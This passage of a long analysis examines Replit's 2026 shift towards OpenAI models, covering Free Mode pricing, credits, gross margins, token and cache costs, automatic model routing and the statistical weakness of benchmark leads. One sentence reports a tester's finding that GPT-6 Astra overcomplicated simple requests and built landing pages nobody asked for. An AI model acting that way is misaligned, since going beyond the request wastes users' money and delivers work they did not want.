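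Suppose the barber asks for something harder, such as taking deposits and refunding them when customers cancel in time. Accounts differ on whether the agent asks her before switching models. Catasta told Forlini that the agent automatically sends such a request to a more sophisticated model and returns to Free Mode as soon as possible. OpenAI identifies that model as GPT-5.6 Sol and says the project's context carries over in both directions. But according to Replit's customer FAQ, *Free Agent Mode*, the agent first explains that a paid mode would do the job better and asks for permission. She can approve the paid mode for that one request, after which she returns to Free Mode, or refuse and continue with Luna.

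Both descriptions may be accurate if the agent detects the harder task automatically and then asks before charging for it. The customer page is the better guide to what customers pay because Replit wrote it to answer that question. Replit has good reason to charge for Sol, which costs 25 times as much per token as Luna at the July 30 prices.

| What the barber does | What she pays beyond her subscription |
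|---|---|
| Plans, builds or edits in Free Mode | Nothing, until she reaches a limit |
| Approves a paid mode for a harder request | Credits, according to the effort involved |
| Refuses the paid mode | Nothing, but Luna does the work |
| Schedules a job that repeats, such as a daily summary | Credits, within a budget she sets for each run |
| Publishes the page and stores appointments | Credits for hosting, data traffic and storage |

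The last row matters because Replit applies the same monthly credits to publishing and database storage as to its agent. A page that cost nothing extra to build can therefore still use up credits once it is online. According to Replit, the Core plan includes $20 of credits a month, and unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle.

Replit's documentation leaves more room to change the model than the August announcement did. Replit's *Free Mode* says only that Replit selects the model for each request, so Replit could replace Luna with a newer or cheaper model without rewriting that page. The wording suggests that Luna is not the only choice, although it may also cover the handover to a stronger model.

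Free Mode also doesn't cover large companies, whose workspaces still used automatic model choice in late November, according to an updated version of Replit's *Free Agent Mode*. OpenAI is therefore the Free Mode default only for individuals and small teams, which is little evidence of which models Replit's corporate customers use.

### Objections to the name and the plans

Forlini pointed out on the day of the launch that Free Mode still required a subscription. Replit comes closest to a reply on its customer page, where it addresses whether Free Mode is really free. It says the mode is included with subscriptions and "is not a free plan on its own". That is clear enough, but customers have to open the help pages to find it.

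The same page complicates Forlini's account because it lists Free Mode as also available on Starter, Replit's free plan. For Starter users, Free Mode was mostly a new name for the older Lite mode. They had a daily cap, could not switch to Power or Max, and did not get what Replit's billing page calls a "full build".

In November, Replit closed Starter to new users. Existing users kept a limited allowance, but eligible new customers could try Replit only through a three-day trial of Core, which required a payment method. Three months after Replit introduced Free Mode, new users could no longer use it for long without paying. Toolradar counts six direct competitors, including Lovable and Bolt, and all six offer a free plan.

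Subscribers can get much the same simple conversation elsewhere for free. On August 6, two weeks before Free Mode, OpenAI made Luna the default model for free users of ChatGPT and gave them unlimited text chats, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The barber could plan her booking page there for free, so her $20 makes more sense as payment for the credits and for Replit's harness, which turns the plan into a working page.

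Replit claimed that Free Mode would let Core subscribers create up to 30 times more, according to Plushcap's *Replit Introduces Free Mode to Expand What is Possible with AI*, a summary of the launch post by Masad and Catasta. The summary gives no baseline. The price cut alone would let a fixed budget buy five times as much Luna usage, so Replit was probably comparing Luna with a much more expensive model. "Up to" means most subscribers could see a smaller gain.

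When Replit posted on August 25 that people could do more in Free Mode while worrying less, one user complained in a reply that it had stopped after six minutes, according to traeai's *In Free Mode you can actually do more, while worrying about less*, a machine-written summary in Chinese. The summary doesn't make clear whether the user had run out of allowance or lost the connection, and one complaint is little evidence of how often either happens.

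Softr, which sells a competing tool for building applications, makes a more general objection. It acknowledges that Replit asks before starting paid work, but says the confirmation request doesn't show the final cost. A vague instruction to improve a page's design can cost far more than a request for one sorting button, and the customer finds out afterwards. Softr benefits from making Replit look unpredictable, but the criticism follows from how effort-based pricing works. It matters more with Free Mode, because the barber may move in a single click from work that costs her nothing extra to a request with an unknown price.

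The new names also made prices harder to compare, because Power Mode was now the middle setting, formerly called Economy, instead of the top one. Replit responded that existing settings would carry over and that the new Power Mode would cost the same as Economy, with equal or better results. A user who remembered Power as the top setting could still choose it and get a weaker selection of models than expected.

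In spring 2025, a Core subscriber who paid annually got $25 of credits a month for $20. By December 2026, the annual rate had fallen to $17 a month and the credits to $20. Subscribers paid $3 less a month and had $5 less to spend on the more powerful models, including Claude, but they also had Free Mode.

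## What the models cost Replit, and automatic model choice

Cost was the first reason Masad gave for turning to OpenAI. Public prices show a saving only on cheaper models such as OpenAI's Luna, which costs a small fraction of what Anthropic charges for Opus or Fable. The two companies charge the same per token for their most powerful models, so any saving there has to come from using fewer tokens or failing less often.

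### Replit's margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for Replit are mainly models and hosting. In April 2025 it was negative 14 percent, according to Asplund, so Replit spent $114 serving customers for every $100 they paid. By July it had risen to 23 percent. Sacra's *Replit Margin Volatility from LLMs* reports that the margin ranged from negative 14 to 36 percent during 2025 and attributes the swings to the cost of language models.

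Replit's old prices probably explain the worst month. The second version of its agent, launched that February, worked alone for much longer than the first, but Replit charged a flat fee per checkpoint however many tokens the agent used. Lago's *Why Replit's $9B Valuation Looks Cheap* reports that Masad admitted this version's pricing was "out of whack", because the models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost more to run than Replit charged for them. Effort-based pricing eased the problem, since customers now pay more for longer jobs. Asplund also credits a shift in revenue towards hosting and storage, where Replit earns much more than from reselling tokens.

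The figures for 2026 are vaguer. Masad said in May, in TechCrunch's *Replit's Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal, fighting Apple*, that Replit had been "gross margin positive for over a year". That means the margin turned positive no later than about April 2025, the month for which Asplund reports a loss, so the two accounts may be only weeks apart. "Positive" could mean 1 percent or 50. Asplund (2026), in *Replit passes $500M/year*, mentions a margin of about 85 percent, but seems to mean the business-software companies that Replit wants to resemble rather than Replit.

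Masad has also claimed margins above 80 percent on large corporate accounts, according to Lago. If that was already true in mid-2025, those accounts could have produced Replit's entire 23 percent margin with only about 29 percent of its revenue. All other customers combined would then have brought in no gross profit. The real split may have been different, but cheap models matter most for small subscribers, whom Replit moved to Luna in August.

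### Prices per token

The prices below for Luna, Terra and Sol are the ones OpenAI announced on July 30. Opus costs half as much as Fable 5, as it did when Fable 5 came out in June.

| Model | Supplier | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $2 | $12 |
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $5 | $30 |
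| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Anthropic | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10 | $50 |

The Astra price comes from MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents. Kew's *Claude Fable 5 is out* reports that Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model open only to selected organisations. Fable 5.1 kept the same price, according to Latent Space (2026).

MindStudio lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, below OpenAI's July price of $5 and $30. OpenAI may have cut the price again before Astra came out, but MindStudio's own estimate of the cost per task suggests that the lower price is a mistake. It estimates that a task costs about 75 percent more on Astra than on Sol at maximum effort, with roughly 10 percent fewer output tokens on some tasks. If Sol cost $4 and $20, Astra would cost two and a half times as much per token, and a 10 percent saving on output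 would not reduce the difference to 75 percent. At Sol's July price, Astra costs between 1.7 and 2 times as much per token, which fits the estimate.

At these prices, a company that replaced Fable with Astra would save nothing per token, and one that replaced Opus with Sol would pay a little more for output. Sol and Astra are the models Masad praised on stage for their performance. The large saving comes from Luna, which costs about a fiftieth as much as Fable. If cost was a strong reason for Replit to turn to OpenAI, it was probably because much of the work Replit's subscribers ask for is simple enough for Luna.

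### Stored context

An agent's bill depends heavily on repeated text, because the harness resends the history with every call. Suppliers can store text that a model has just read and charge less when the harness sends it again, which they call a cache read.

In the barber's 20-step job, only 40,000 of the 420,000 input tokens are new. At $10 per million tokens, the whole input would cost $4.20. If we assume, for illustration, that stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the same input would cost $0.78.

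Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75 percent when it released Fable 5.1. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the new model wrote 1.7 times as many output tokens and that the average task cost 20 percent more, according to Latent Space. To see how the cost could rise despite the price cut, suppose Fable 5 writes 20,000 tokens of output over the 20 steps of the barber's job.

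| Part of the bill (illustrative) | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 new input tokens | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 380,000 stored input tokens | $0.38 | $0.10 |
| Output (20,000 tokens, then 34,000) | $1.00 | $1.70 |
| Total | $1.78 | $2.20 |

The total rises by nearly a quarter, even though no price per token has gone up and one has fallen sharply. A job with a longer history and less new code could have become cheaper.

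Stored context also means that each switch to an expensive model in the middle of a job adds a charge, because one model can't use the text stored for another. By the last step, the barber's history is 40,000 tokens long. Under the same assumptions, the model that has been working all along reads it for about 6 cents. A new model at Fable's price has to read it all at the full rate, for 40 cents. Luna would also have to read it at the full rate, but at its price that costs less than a cent.

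### Cost per finished task

A cheap attempt is no bargain if it fails. If a model succeeds with the same probability on every attempt, and each failure means starting again, the average number of attempts is one divided by the success rate. So:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cheap model costs $0.40 per attempt at the barber's booking form and succeeds 40 percent of the time. A better model costs $0.80 per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time. The cheap model then costs $1.00 per working form and the better one $0.89. If testing each attempt adds $0.20, the costs rise to $1.50 and $1.11, because the cheap model's failures have to be tested too.

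The formula only roughly describes what happens inside Replit Agent. When a test fails, the agent usually repairs the code instead of starting again, which costs less than a full attempt. But a model that misunderstands how refunds work may get them wrong every time, in which case retrying only adds to the bill. Replit pays for every failed attempt in Free Mode, while effort-based pricing in the paid modes can pass at least part of the cost to the customer.

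Masad applied similar reasoning to Fable 5, the most expensive Claude model on sale at Replit. In a post dated June 12, four months before he cited cost as a reason to prefer OpenAI, Masad (2026) praised his team for making Fable's cost bearable and argued that its lack of mistakes made it more economical overall. Fable cost twice as much per token as Opus, so by the formula, with equal token use, it would have to succeed at least twice as often to justify its price. That is impossible if Opus succeeds more than half the time. Masad could still be right if Fable needed fewer steps, or if he was also counting customers who leave after a failure.

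The harness can change the success rate as much as the model does. Jain's *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares agents building the same web service, with and without a harness that gave them precise specifications and test results as they worked. An application counted as a success only if it started and passed all 178 tests in a separate set. Jain ran each combination ten times.

GPT-6 Luna succeeded in three of ten runs without the harness and in all ten with it, at $0.273 a run. GPT-6 Sol succeeded every time without the harness, at $0.406 a run. Luna with the harness therefore matched Sol's success rate for a third less. Without the harness, Luna would have had to cost about 8 cents a run to match the $0.273 per success it achieved with it.

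The harness raised Sol's average cost to $2.679 a run without improving anything the tests measured. Token use rose more than tenfold but the cost rose less than sevenfold, probably because much of the extra input was stored text.

Jain, who founded the software-testing company Specmatic, expected the harness to save tokens, but with Sol it didn't. However, he tested only one task, with a detailed brief. The barber gives Replit only a sentence or two. Replit's testing agent has to work out what a correct booking page would do, so Replit may find it harder than Jain did to make Luna reliable.

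Evidence conflicts on which of the two most expensive models costs more to use. Arbisoft's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces Artificial Analysis figures of $4.72 per coding task for one model and $9.18 for the other. Astra appears to be the cheaper one, although each model ran in a different harness. MindStudio describes a tester's results on larger builds, where Astra cost more than Fable 5.1 and succeeded less often. The tester also complained that Astra overcomplicated simple requests and produced landing pages nobody had asked for. These results come from one person at pay-per-token prices, but larger builds are closer to what Replit sells than short coding exercises are.

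### How Intelligent Model Routing works

Fable's price led many developers to divide their work between models. The developer Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that before Fable, each new model cost the same as the last or less and covered up most weaknesses in a harness. Fable was much better but very expensive, and Opus and its rivals were good enough for most code, so, he wrote, "we started to think about what work went where".

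Replit was already doing some of this. According to Podcast Digest's *Replit CEO*, Masad described Anthropic as the workhorse in a podcast but said Replit was sending more tokens to Google's Gemini for searching through code. Search is easy to hand to another model because a second agent can look through the files and return only what it found, which lets the main model keep its stored context.

Masad also argued there that companies start to focus on cost when models approach a plateau, because switching to a cheaper model then loses little quality. His praise for Fable's lack of mistakes fits poorly with the idea of a plateau. But routing saves money whenever some tasks are easy, even if the best models keep improving.

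Since August 26, Intelligent Model Routing has made these choices for Replit's customers, based on the company's own tests of models on real tasks. Replit doesn't disclose how heavily it weighs quality, speed and cost. The router selects a model and an effort level, which is roughly how much reasoning the model does, and can change both as the work becomes harder or easier. If the barber asks for deposits and refunds, a powerful model might work out the payment rules and a cheaper one might reword the confirmation email.

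Core and Pro subscribers who choose a model manually in Power or Max Mode can also set its effort level. According to Replit, the routing setting, called Auto, also chooses between Power and Max in large companies' workspaces, but employees can turn it off and pick any model their company allows.

Administrators decide which models those are. According to Replit's August notice, they can enable all of a supplier's models, some of them or none, and can set different rules for individual workspaces. By mid-November, though, Replit required at least one model from each main supplier, so a company could limit its employees to a single Claude model but couldn't remove Claude altogether.

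Manual choice also lets subscribers check Replit's automatic choices. When a fixed subscription covers the tokens, Replit saves money every time the router picks a cheaper model, even if the result is slightly worse. A subscriber who suspects this is happening in a paid mode can give the same task to a model she chooses and compare the results.

### The claim of 65 percent lower cost

Replit reports that in its own tests, routing matched the output quality of the previous version of Max Mode at 65 percent lower cost. The announcement doesn't identify the tasks, the models or the way Replit measured quality. If Replit averaged its quality scores, routing could have done better on some tasks and worse on others. The claim also doesn't cover speed, one of the three things the router is supposed to balance.

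The baseline makes the result look better than it would in a harder test. Max was Replit's most expensive mode, and a customer who used it for everything paid for a powerful model even to change the colour of a button. Almost any sensible division of work between models would beat that. A harder test would compare routing with the choices of a careful customer who picks models by hand, or with using one mid-priced model for everything.

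It is also unclear whether the cost that fell was Replit's own bill for tokens or the credits that customers spend, and the two needn't fall by the same amount. Replit doesn't say whether it counted failed attempts. If the router used Luna, some of the saving may have come from OpenAI's price cut four weeks earlier, which would have made any system using Luna cheaper.

A saving of this size is still plausible. Suppose Replit had done all its work on Fable 5 and then moved two thirds of the tokens to Luna. Its bill would fall by about 65 percent. Moving everything from Fable to Opus would save only half, so a router choosing between those two could not produce a saving this large at list prices unless it also used fewer tokens.

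### Whether Replit needed to leave a supplier

In that example, Replit keeps using both suppliers, but Anthropic loses two thirds of its income from the account. OpenAI handles most of the tokens but receives only about 4 percent of the money, because Luna is so cheap. Replit could therefore have dropped out of Anthropic's five largest customers through routing alone, without ending any agreement. OpenAI could also have become Replit's main supplier by volume while Anthropic still received most of the spending.

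With routing, Replit does not need to drop either company to cut costs. A router that works well sends Claude only the tasks on which it is worth its price. Removing Claude would therefore save nothing on other tasks, and would shift Claude's tasks to models that do them worse or cost more. It would also leave Replit less protected against price rises and interruptions like the suspension of Fable 5 in June.

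A company still has reasons to favour one supplier. A negotiated discount may depend on volume, and each handover to an expensive model wastes stored context. Somebody also has to write and test instructions for every model, which Catasta considered very hard in 2025.

Factory's *Droid 1.0* (2026) argues instead that building for many models improves a harness, because engineers who tune it for one model can't easily tell real progress from adjustments to that model's quirks. Factory has an interest in this argument, since it sells a coding agent that runs on several suppliers' models. But Replit also supports at least 17 models, and the extra work of keeping Claude among them is probably small compared with what Replit would lose by dropping Claude.

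## The benchmarks behind the claim that OpenAI's models build apps better

Masad's remaining reason for turning to OpenAI was performance. *Streit um Partnerschaft* attributes to him the claim that OpenAI's models are consistently better at vibe coding. Public test results from 2026 don't support that. Claude was slightly ahead on Replit's own benchmark in May, and the best Claude models of mid-October are slightly ahead of their OpenAI rivals on a separate test, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026). Both leads are small enough that they could be due to chance. Vals AI's results do support the narrower claim that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within six points of the best Claude model of the time at less than a third of the cost.

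### Replit's public and private tests

The public benchmark among those Masad cited in favour of Sol and Astra is probably ViBench. He recommended it on X in early June, writing that software-engineering benchmarks "don't necessarily capture app building capabilities". Many of those benchmarks test whether a model can fix a bug in an existing program, whereas Replit's customers start with a sentence and no code.

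Replit hasn't published its private results, some of which may come from a newer version of the benchmark. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products that Replit uses to select its models. Replit released eight and kept nine private. Keeping tasks private is sensible because a public task can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat a solution it has seen. Catasta posted the paper on November 3, less than three weeks after Masad's talk, so Replit was probably using some form of the new benchmark when he spoke.

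Replit also compares models on its own customers. It gives the old model to one group and the new one to another, then looks at how many people keep working, what they spend, how satisfied they seem and whether they publish anything. It tests most changes to the agent this way, including changes of model, according to ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own account. Another system, Telescope, groups session records by what went wrong, so engineers can see whether, for example, payment pages keep failing.

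Such tests could justify Replit's choice better than any public leaderboard because they involve paying customers, but they are also hard to interpret. A new model that costs less per session may be more efficient, or it may have stopped doing something useful without anyone noticing. Masad may have seen good results for Sol in these tests, but others can learn little from them without the figures.

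### How ViBench tests an application

Vaezipoor gives a booking system for a barber shop as an example of a ViBench task. The team took applications that Replit's users had built, removed identifying details and wrote a plain-English document for each. The document describes what the application should do and leaves the technical choices open. For the barber shop, it might require that customers can see free times and book or cancel appointments, and that two people can't book the same slot.

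The agent under test receives this document and must build a running application. It chooses the database, programming framework and page layout.

People write the test plans used to check whether the result works. A plan describes what a user would do and what should happen. For instance, if one customer books Tuesday at ten, another customer who logs in should see that time is no longer free.

A second AI agent, ViBench's evaluator, carries out the plans in a web browser. It explores the page step by step, as a person would, to find the booking button. Conventional browser tests look for a button by its name in the code, which doesn't work when every model picks its own names. The evaluator also writes and runs short pieces of code as it goes, which lets it handle uploaded files, lost connections and applications with several kinds of user.

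In ViBench's zero-to-one task, the agent builds an application from a description alone. In other tasks, it adds a feature to an existing application, either a sound reference version or one that the same model built earlier. The second variant is closer to the barber's situation once her page is online. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) found that seven of nine models did worse when extending their own code than when extending the reference version.

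Zhong and colleagues found that the evaluator agreed with human experts on 99 percent of 1,082 test steps. But a strict benchmark counts an application as correct only if everything works. If an application takes 40 steps to test and the evaluator's errors are independent, it will misjudge at least one step in about a third of applications (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Some of those errors will mark a working application as a failure. The errors add noise to a close ranking, but they don't favour OpenAI or Anthropic unless the evaluator misreads one company's page designs more often.

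### Claude's narrow leads before October

The published ViBench results that name models put Claude first twice.

| Results | What the agents did | Best Claude model | Best OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, 2026 | Built and extended 15 applications | Opus 4.6: 45.7% | GPT-5.2: 41.9% |
| Leaderboard, May 2026 | Built 24 applications from scratch | Opus 4.8: 87.8% | GPT-5.5: 86.5% |

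The paper reports Pass@1 scores, the share of tasks a model gets fully right on its first attempt. Zhong and colleagues tested nine models on 105 tasks, and the percentages correspond to 48 successes for Opus 4.6 and 44 for GPT-5.2. None of the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored above 12 percent.

By May the top scores had nearly doubled. Vaezipoor takes this to mean that models had become better at building whole applications, and they probably had. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, though, because the paper mixes zero-to-one tasks with extensions, while the May figures cover only zero-to-one tasks. Zhong and colleagues found building from scratch harder than extending a sound application, so dropping the extensions could easily have lowered the scores.

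The scoring method may also have changed. If each of the 24 applications simply passed or failed, a model could score 87.5 percent (21 of 24) or 91.7 percent (22 of 24) in a single run, but not 87.8. Pass-or-fail scoring could produce that figure only if the full set were run at least 12 times. An average of partial scores could produce it easily, with an application that passes nine of ten checks counting as 0.9. *Partial Routing* (2026), a paper on dividing work between AI models, reports scores of this kind from single runs of 15 ViBench applications, including 74.3, which no whole number of passes out of 15 can give.

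Partial scores can make a model look far more reliable than a customer would find it. In ViBench 2.0, the three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds. The benchmark has 544 test plans for 17 products, or 32 each on average. If a model has a 98 percent chance of passing each plan, and failures are independent, it passes all 32 only 52 percent of the time. At 97 percent per plan, that falls to 38 percent. Even if only one button out of 32 on the barber's page is broken, she may not be able to use the page if that button takes bookings.

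### What a gap of 1.3 points can show

Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 1.3 points in May. The benchmark has 24 applications, so each counts for 4.2 points, and that lead is less than a third of one application.

To see how large a gap chance alone can produce, suppose that each application passes or fails, that each model attempts it once, that the results are independent, and that both models truly succeed 87 percent of the time. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score, is then:

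standard error = √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 24) ≈ 6.9 points

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 9.7 points. Two equally good models would often finish ten points apart, so a lead of 1.3 points is no evidence that either is better. The benchmark would need roughly 5,000 applications for a lead that small to reach about two standard errors, the usual threshold for distinguishing a difference from chance.

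These assumptions are somewhat too pessimistic. Both models built the same applications, so a difficult one probably lowered both scores, and the difference between them therefore varies less by chance. If the models disagreed on only a tenth of the applications, the standard error of the difference would fall to 6.5 points. Partial scores would reduce it further. If the two models' scores on an application typically differed by 10 points, the standard error would be about 2 points, still more than the gap.

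Another possible reading of the May figures is that there were more tasks than applications and each task counted equally. The smallest number of tasks that gives both percentages would then be 74, of which Opus 4.8 would have passed 65 and GPT-5.5 would have passed 64.

The 3.8-point lead in the paper doesn't show which company's models are better either. Its standard error is nearly 7 points by the first method, and the true standard error could be larger because the 105 tasks came from only 15 applications and are not independent.

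So ViBench gave Replit no strong reason to prefer either supplier in May. Masad still favoured Claude in June, when he praised Fable 5 for making so few mistakes. His October claim can only be right if OpenAI pulled ahead over the summer. It had time to do so, and released three new versions of Sol between July and early October.

### Which Sol Masad meant

Masad apparently did not say which version of Sol he meant. By the day of the talk, Replit's customers could have used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.1 Sol. His use of the present tense most naturally suggests GPT-6.1 Sol, which Replit had offered for about two weeks. But if his evidence came from tests Replit ran in September, he may have meant GPT-6 Sol. There is less doubt about Astra, since GPT-6 Astra was the version on sale.

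The choice of Sol matters because the two recent versions performed very differently on Vibe Code Bench. In this benchmark, Vals AI, which tests AI models, gives each model a description of a web application to build. The descriptions are less than a page long and contain no technical terms. Language models drafted the ideas from consulting cases, freelance jobs and startups, and product managers and engineers revised them. One of the applications is "Zeeter", a small social network where people post short messages and follow each other.

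The model has up to five hours, or 1,000 turns, to build the application. It gets a database, a test version of the payment service Stripe and a dummy email system. An AI agent then clicks through 20 to 60 tests, and a second model checks each failure against screenshots and other records before the failure counts. A test passes only if every step in it succeeds. The final score is the share of tests passed, averaged across applications, so an application with a broken refund button still gets most of the points.

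Vals AI introduced the current grading on November 23, so Masad can't have seen these scores in October. The older grading counted a test as passed when 90 percent of its steps succeeded, and its scores aren't comparable with the new ones. Vals AI regraded the applications that the models had already built, so the table below shows how models from around the time of the talk compare under the new rules. Their order on the October leaderboard may have been different.

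| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.88% | $19.73 | 61 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.73% | $33.37 | 58 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.49% | $35.77 | 96 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.53% | $38.51 | 39 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.59% | $6.07 | 35 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.10% | $6.23 | 75 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.60% | $26.36 | 39 minutes |
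| GPT-6 Luna | 65.31% | $1.35 | 37 minutes |

Three Claude models rank above the best OpenAI model, but the differences at the top are small. The test set has 50 applications, and if two models' scores on the same application typically differ by 20 points, the standard error of the gap between their averages is about 2.8 points. Fable 5.1's lead of 1.2 points over GPT-6 Astra is then too small to be meaningful, and its lead of 3.6 points over GPT-6.1 Sol could well be chance. Sonnet 5.5's lead of 5.8 points over GPT-6.1 Sol is borderline, at about two standard errors. The table gives no evidence that OpenAI's models were better, though they could have been equally good.

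### Sol's advantage is its cost

GPT-6.1 Sol cost $6.23 per application, less than a fifth as much as Fable 5.1 and less than a third as much as Sonnet 5.5. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, cost more than four times as much and scored lower. Most of the saving seems to come from lower token use, which fell from 64 million tokens per application to fewer than 22 million.

This matters to a company that sells subscriptions for $20 a month. At Vals AI's costs, building one application with Fable 5.1 would cost Replit more than the barber pays for a month, while the same monthly payment would cover three built with Sol. If Masad was comparing what models can do within a realistic budget, Sol could have come first in Replit's tests even though Claude built slightly better applications with unlimited spending. In that case, performance and cost would be the same reason for the change.

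The same argument doesn't work for Astra, the other model Masad named. GPT-6 Astra cost more than Fable 5.1 and scored a little lower. A tester whose results MindStudio described had found much the same on larger builds. Astra's clear advantage was speed, as it took 39 minutes and Fable 5.1 took 58.

Sol's cost advantage over Anthropic's models was also short-lived. Replit added Haiku 5.5 to its menu the day after Masad's talk. Haiku scored 1.5 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol, cost 16 cents less and took less than half the time.

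Luna is the only OpenAI model in the table that is clearly weaker, scoring more than 15 points below Sonnet 5.5. The version in the table is also newer than the one Replit used when it launched Free Mode in August, so performance can't explain why Replit made Luna the default there.

By December 3, the table included newer models from both companies. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.52 percent at $22.13 per application. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.48 percent at $3.23, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.57 percent at $7.92. Anthropic was still ahead on quality, but OpenAI had cut the cost per application by nearly half for Sol and by almost four fifths for Astra. OpenAI's case on value was therefore stronger than it had been at the time of the talk seven weeks earlier.

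If Replit chose on value alone, however, it would not choose OpenAI. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.64 percent at 58 cents per application, within half a point of GPT-6.1 Sol for less than a tenth of the cost. Replit may have good reasons not to make such a model its main one. No open-weight model delivered a single fully working product in ViBench 2.0, which suggests that a model can have a respectable average score even if many of its applications don't quite work.

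General programming tests don't support Masad's claim either. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led on the software engineering part, 167 to 164. Astra's overall lead came from other subjects, especially mathematics. Masad made a fair point in June that software-engineering tests don't capture the building of applications, but Vibe Code Bench does test this, and OpenAI doesn't lead there either.

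### Who built ViBench, and who gains from it

Georgian and Replit, which began working on ViBench in July 2025, both have money at stake in it. Georgian invested in Replit's funding round of about $250 million that August, so it benefits when Replit looks careful about quality. Vaezipoor writes that the joint research strengthened the companies' relationship and contributed to Georgian leading Replit's next round, in March 2026.

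That interest doesn't obviously favour one model supplier over another. Replit relied heavily on Claude when Zhong and colleagues published their results, in which Claude came first, but the lead was so small that deliberate favouritism towards Anthropic seems unlikely. Since August 2026, Replit has had more reason to welcome results that favour OpenAI, but it would lose customers if it chose a worse model.

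Replit uses ViBench to improve its agent as well as to compare models. ZenML describes a process in which AI agents study failures, propose changes to Replit Agent and test each change on ViBench before engineers decide whether to adopt it. After months of this, the agent will tend to suit the benchmark's tasks and the models Replit used while adjusting it. A model new to Replit could score badly because nobody had yet written instructions that suited it.

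Model developers could also start training their models to do well on the test. Vaezipoor reports talks with Anthropic and Google about adopting ViBench, and hopes that they and OpenAI will use it to improve their models. Models trained on tasks like those in ViBench may improve faster on the benchmark than they do for the barber. The nine products that Replit holds back give some protection, but outsiders cannot repeat that half of the test.

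### How a different harness can reverse a ranking

Vals AI runs every model in its own modified version of OpenHands, a publicly available harness. The comparison is fair in the sense that all the models get the same tools. But Replit's customers use Replit's harness, and a model that does well in one harness may do worse in another.

The security company Endor Labs ran the same models in different coding tools in the same week, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). In Codex, OpenAI's own tool, 61.5 percent of GPT-5.5's code worked correctly, compared with 87.2 percent in Cursor. For Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the figures were 87.2 percent in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, and 91.1 percent in Cursor. Opus 4.7 therefore led by nearly 26 points when each model ran in its maker's own tool, but by less than 4 when both ran in Cursor.

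The ranking didn't change in that test, but the move to Cursor raised GPT-5.5's score by almost 22 points more than Opus 4.7's. A difference a third that size would put GPT-6.1 Sol ahead of every Claude model in the table above. *Streit um Partnerschaft* could therefore be reporting Masad's claim correctly, and the claim could be true of Replit Agent, even though OpenAI's models trail in OpenHands.

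Small changes within one harness can also matter. *Partial Routing* describes experiments in which a lead model builds ViBench applications and can hand parts of the work to another model. Without guidance on how to do this, the score was 73.3 at a cost of $0.64. With the most successful set of rules, the score was 88.1 at $0.60, with the same number of hand-offs (ten across 15 applications). These figures come from one run, so part of the difference may be luck, but the gain of nearly 15 points is far larger than any gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models on either benchmark.

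Anthropic's engineers have similarly found, in a passage quoted in the essay *The harness is the car*, that the setup of the computers running the tests can shift coding scores by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models.

Replit's history makes it hard to guess which model this effect favoured. Catasta's team spent much of 2024 and 2025 fitting its instructions to Claude, which should have given Claude an advantage in Replit Agent. But Replit has supported many models since July 2026 and has worked closely with OpenAI since at least August, so it may have adapted its instructions to Sol in the weeks before the talk. A fair test would give both models the same customer requests inside Replit Agent, with comparable effort spent on the instructions for each, and report how many applications worked, what they cost and how well they worked after later changes.

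## When a model supplier competes with its customers: Windsurf in 2025 and Replit in 2026

Of his three reasons for turning to OpenAI, Masad explained the quality of the partnership least. The published accounts of his talk contain no example of something Anthropic did wrong. When he softened his position days later, he again listed the strength of the partnership without describing it. Replit's notices from those weeks contain no complaint about Anthropic either. He may have found OpenAI a better partner without having any complaint about Anthropic.

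Anthropic was still presenting the relationship as close in May 2026. Catasta appears in Anthropic's *The Problem Solvers*, a series of filmed conversations between company founders and the Anthropic engineers "deeply embedded in their work". The series is marketing, but it suggests that Replit was getting engineers' time from Anthropic as well as a model.

Masad's motive is therefore unknown. But a company that resells another company's models has good reasons to worry about its supplier, and the coding tool Windsurf faced most of them within a few weeks in 2025.

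### Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf

Windsurf sold a code editor with a built-in AI agent that could run on models from several suppliers. It reached $100 million in annual revenue by April 2025, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Windsurf recommended Claude to its users, but it also competed with Claude Code, the programming agent Anthropic had released that February.

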